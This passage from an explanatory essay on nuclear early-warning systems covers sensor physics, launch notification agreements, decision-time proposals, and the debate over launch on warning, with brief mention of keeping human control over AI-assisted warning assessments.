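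The Nuclear Threat Initiative calls questions of human control "insufficient" for this reason. It asks what control means if leaders depend on AI's assessments, or if AI speeds events up so much that people need it to keep pace. Its proposed fail-safe reviews would examine the whole system instead of only the last decision. The group also warns that older reviews could assume that systems mostly behaved as designed and that engineers could test them adequately, which may no longer be true. It says the people who build advanced AI generally don't understand nuclear operations, and many nuclear officers don't understand advanced AI. A good review would therefore need both kinds of expertise.

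Others want an explicit promise about warning. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* ("How could fake videos lead to the end of the world?") summarises a *Foreign Affairs* article in which Erin Dumbacher argues that people should keep control of early-warning systems until engineers can prevent faults such as AI inventing facts. Such a promise would close the gap in the launch pledges, but it would need to define control. For a warning crew, a useful definition might be that an officer can see each sensor's report separately, can reject the AI's assessment, and has time to do both.

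### What new sensors could see sooner

A better satellite cannot gain much time at the very start. Cloud and water vapour absorb heat from a rocket near the ground, so a satellite may not see the launch until the missile is about 10 km up. If it accelerates upwards at 10 metres per second squared, it reaches that height after

*t* = √(2 × 10,000/10) ≈ 45 seconds.

On Blair's timetable, a satellite detects the missile after a minute. A perfect satellite might therefore save about 15 seconds if there is thick cloud, and more if the sky is clear.

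Extra viewing angles would help more. Two satellites can fix a missile's position by comparing the directions in which they see it. If each is at distance *r* and its direction is wrong by a small angle *δ* (in radians), the error in position is roughly

*rδ*/sin *θ*,

where *θ* is the angle between the two lines of sight. At 60 degrees the error is about 1.2*rδ*. At 5 degrees it is about 11.5*rδ*, or ten times as large. Satellites that are far apart can therefore establish a missile's heading sooner than satellites close together. This would have been useful in January 2022, when a poor viewing angle may have made a North Korean test look like a threat to the United States.

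New evidence would be most valuable between motor burnout and radar detection. A warhead gives off about as much heat as an electric heater, and a rocket's plume gives off many thousands of times more. The warhead is very faint from a traditional warning satellite about 36,000 km up. A sensor 2,000 km from the warhead would receive (36,000/2,000)², or 324, times as much of its heat as the satellite does.

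Since 2023 the Pentagon has been launching infrared satellites into orbits about 1,000 km up. Satellites this low could in principle track warheads between motor burnout and radar detection, which might give a crew confirmation a few minutes before radar could. The evidence would still be infrared, but it would come from the warhead instead of the motor. Tracking would also help distinguish a warhead from a reflection on a cloud, which would not keep climbing through space. To count as an independent source, the low satellites would also have to send their data through separate computers.

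A satellite orbiting at 1,000 km has a view of objects on the ground only out to about 3,400 km, so the Pentagon needs many low satellites, and the system has to pass each track from one to the next. Adding satellites provides more viewing angles but also creates more handovers that can go wrong. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon’s Commercial Tech Hub on the Hunt for Missile Tracking Sensors* describes a plan to demonstrate cheap commercial sensors in orbit that track missiles and tell warheads from decoys. Even if the demonstration succeeded, crews would still need to learn what kinds of false alarm the sensors produced.

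A radar in orbit could detect missiles by a second physical effect much earlier than a ground radar, because it would not have to wait for them to rise above the horizon. But a radar's echo weakens with the fourth power of distance, so doubling the distance leaves one-sixteenth of the signal. The radar would have to fly low or be very powerful, and keeping the launch areas in view from low orbit would take many satellites. The Soviet Union tried ground radars that bounced radio waves off the upper atmosphere to see beyond the horizon, but the disturbed atmosphere near the Arctic made them unreliable.

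None of these sensors would make a missile's destination certain while its motors were burning. If Russia launched ICBMs, a crew with excellent satellites could know by minute 4 that real rockets were flying north, but might still not know whether they were heading for the United States.

### Telling the other side about a launch

Notice of a planned launch costs much less than a satellite. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1988 to notify each other at least 24 hours before launching an ICBM or submarine-launched ballistic missile, giving the launch area and the expected impact area. India and Pakistan agreed in 2005 to give notice of ballistic missile tests. A crew that has the notice can spend most of the assessment window checking that the missile is following the announced path.

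Launch notices work best for tests, which are also the launches most likely to confuse sensors that are working properly. They don't prevent false alarms caused by sunlight, solar flares or faulty chips. The 1988 agreement did not cover research rockets like Norway's in 1995, and the United States and Russia never opened the warning centre they had planned.

An attacker could announce a test and then fire real missiles, so the crew should check whether a notice explains the launch and keep watching. One missile from the announced place at the announced time is probably the test, but fifty missiles, or one heading the wrong way, are not. The lack of a notice is weaker evidence than a notice, because governments can forget or refuse to give one, or launch by mistake. No agreement on planned tests could have provided notice of the cruise missile that India accidentally fired into Pakistan in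 March 2022.

### Giving the crew longer

In July 2026, Nobel laureates meeting in Rome called on nuclear-armed states to lengthen decision times. In their declaration, quoted in Angry Planet's *Which Way to Armageddon?*, they sought more time for "determining the reliability of information received", which addresses verification more directly than the human-control pledges do. They also want at least two people to take part in any decision to use nuclear force. A second person could stop a reckless president, but would help less against a false warning if both people heard the same report from the same crew.

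Extending the deadline slightly might achieve little. In Barrett and colleagues' model, 42 percent of alarms remain unresolved after three minutes and 32 percent after four, so the extra minute would resolve about one alarm in ten. But the model assumes that every minute is equally useful, while evidence arrives unevenly. A crew that had already compared its displays and called the satellite station might learn almost nothing between minutes 7 and 10, and then a great deal when radar data arrived.

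A crew that waited for radar before making its first report would leave the president little or no time to decide. The report would come between minutes 10 and 15. On Blair's timetable, contacting the president and advisers takes up to five minutes, and the briefing takes one more. If contact took the full five minutes, the president would start deliberating between minutes 16 and 21, but the decision is due at about minute 17. A much later first report would therefore rule out launch on warning unless officers sped up the other steps.

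Governments could instead keep the early report and delay what leaders may do with it.

| Rule for launching | Evidence available by then | What the rule gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Launch on warning | Satellites, and usually radar by minute 15 | Nothing |
| No launch until radar agrees | Satellites and radar | A launch before impact if the enemy blinds or destroys the radars |
| No launch until a nuclear explosion | Proof of a nuclear explosion | Most missiles in silos, if the attack is large and accurate |
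| No launch for hours or days | Damage reports and contact with the other side | The same missiles, and perhaps some means of sending orders |

Requiring radar confirmation would prevent a launch based on satellite data alone. It would have little downside in a standard ICBM attack, because the radars should report before the president's deadline. Waiting for an explosion would remove the danger of retaliating for missiles that did not exist, although leaders could still misjudge who had caused the explosion.

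Under any of these rules, officers would still want a provisional assessment within minutes so that bombers could take off and leaders could move to safety. But a mistaken report would trigger only reversible measures. The crew could keep checking while the bombers were in the air, as SAC planned to do in 1961.

Blair and other critics of launch on warning have proposed going further and making a quick launch physically impossible, for instance by storing warheads apart from missiles. In 1990 the physicist Sherman Frankel suggested fitting each missile with a device that would let its owner destroy it in flight after a mistaken launch, as test ranges do with missiles that go off course. On Blair's timetable, American missiles leave their silos only minutes before the first incoming warheads are due to explode. If none exploded, commanders would have most of their own missiles' half-hour flight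 to destroy them. The main objection is that an enemy who learned the codes could destroy them too.

### The case for keeping launch on warning

Silos don't move, so an enemy can aim at them in advance. If each attacking warhead has probability *p* of destroying a silo and the enemy sends *n* at each one, the chance that the silo survives is

(1 − *p*)^*n*,

assuming the warheads succeed or fail independently. With two warheads at 80 percent each, 4 percent of the silos survive, which would leave the United States with 16 of its 400 ICBMs. Supporters of launch on warning argue that an enemy who expected this result might be tempted to attack, and that an enemy who expected to hit empty silos would not be. They also think a president should have the option even if no president ever uses it. The argument may get stronger as arsenals grow. Kimball, in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror*,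 reports that the United States, China and Russia are seeking to modernise their forces, including by deploying more strategic weapons.

The usual answer is that even if an enemy destroyed nearly every silo, submarines it could not find would still be able to retaliate with devastating force. A single submarine with 20 missiles and four warheads on each could fire 80 warheads, five times as many as the surviving ICBMs in the example if each carries one. Attacking the silos would also use up about 800 enemy warheads in this example, whether or not the United States planned to launch its ICBMs on warning.

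Supporters reply that submarines might one day become easier to find, and that it is unwise to rely on one kind of weapon. Their stronger objection is that a submarine that survives an attack is useless if nobody with authority can reach it. An enemy might kill the president and destroy the main command posts, so a country planning to wait would need other leaders, aircraft and radio links that survived. This is a serious problem, but launching the ICBMs early would solve only part of it, because the submarines would need orders too. Better communications would help in every case, including one where the first warning came too late to launch the ICBMs.

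Critics of de-alerting also fear that if both countries had taken their missiles off alert, a crisis could start a race to put them back. The first to finish would gain an advantage, and precautionary preparations could look like the start of an attack. This is a good objection to measures that a country can reverse in a few hours. It applies less to a change in launch plans alone, because the missiles would stay ready and an enemy still could not be sure that a president would wait. But such a change is also easier to ignore in an emergency, especially if officers have kept practising quick launches.

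American policy has moved partly away from launch on warning. The Reagan directive told planners not to depend on it, and in 2013 the Obama administration told the Pentagon to look for ways to reduce its role in planning while keeping the ability to launch on warning. As long as the schedule has to allow for that ability, the crew will have to report early, even if the president is free to wait.

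A president who waits during a real attack may lose several hundred missiles, but the country can still retaliate with others, whereas launching in response to a false alarm starts a nuclear war. In the earlier example, a serious warning with one extra supporting source had only a 9 percent chance of being real. At that probability, the case for launching would have to be that a policy of launching on warning had helped deter attacks beforehand, because firing the missiles would not stop warheads already in flight.

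If the United States alone changed its plans, Russian crews would still face whatever deadline they have now and a mistaken Russian launch would still be possible, though Russian leaders might have slightly less reason to fear a mistaken American one. An agreement by both countries would do more, but each would find it hard to verify that the other was complying. Satellite images can show how many silos a country has and might show workers removing warheads, but they cannot show what orders a launch crew has received.
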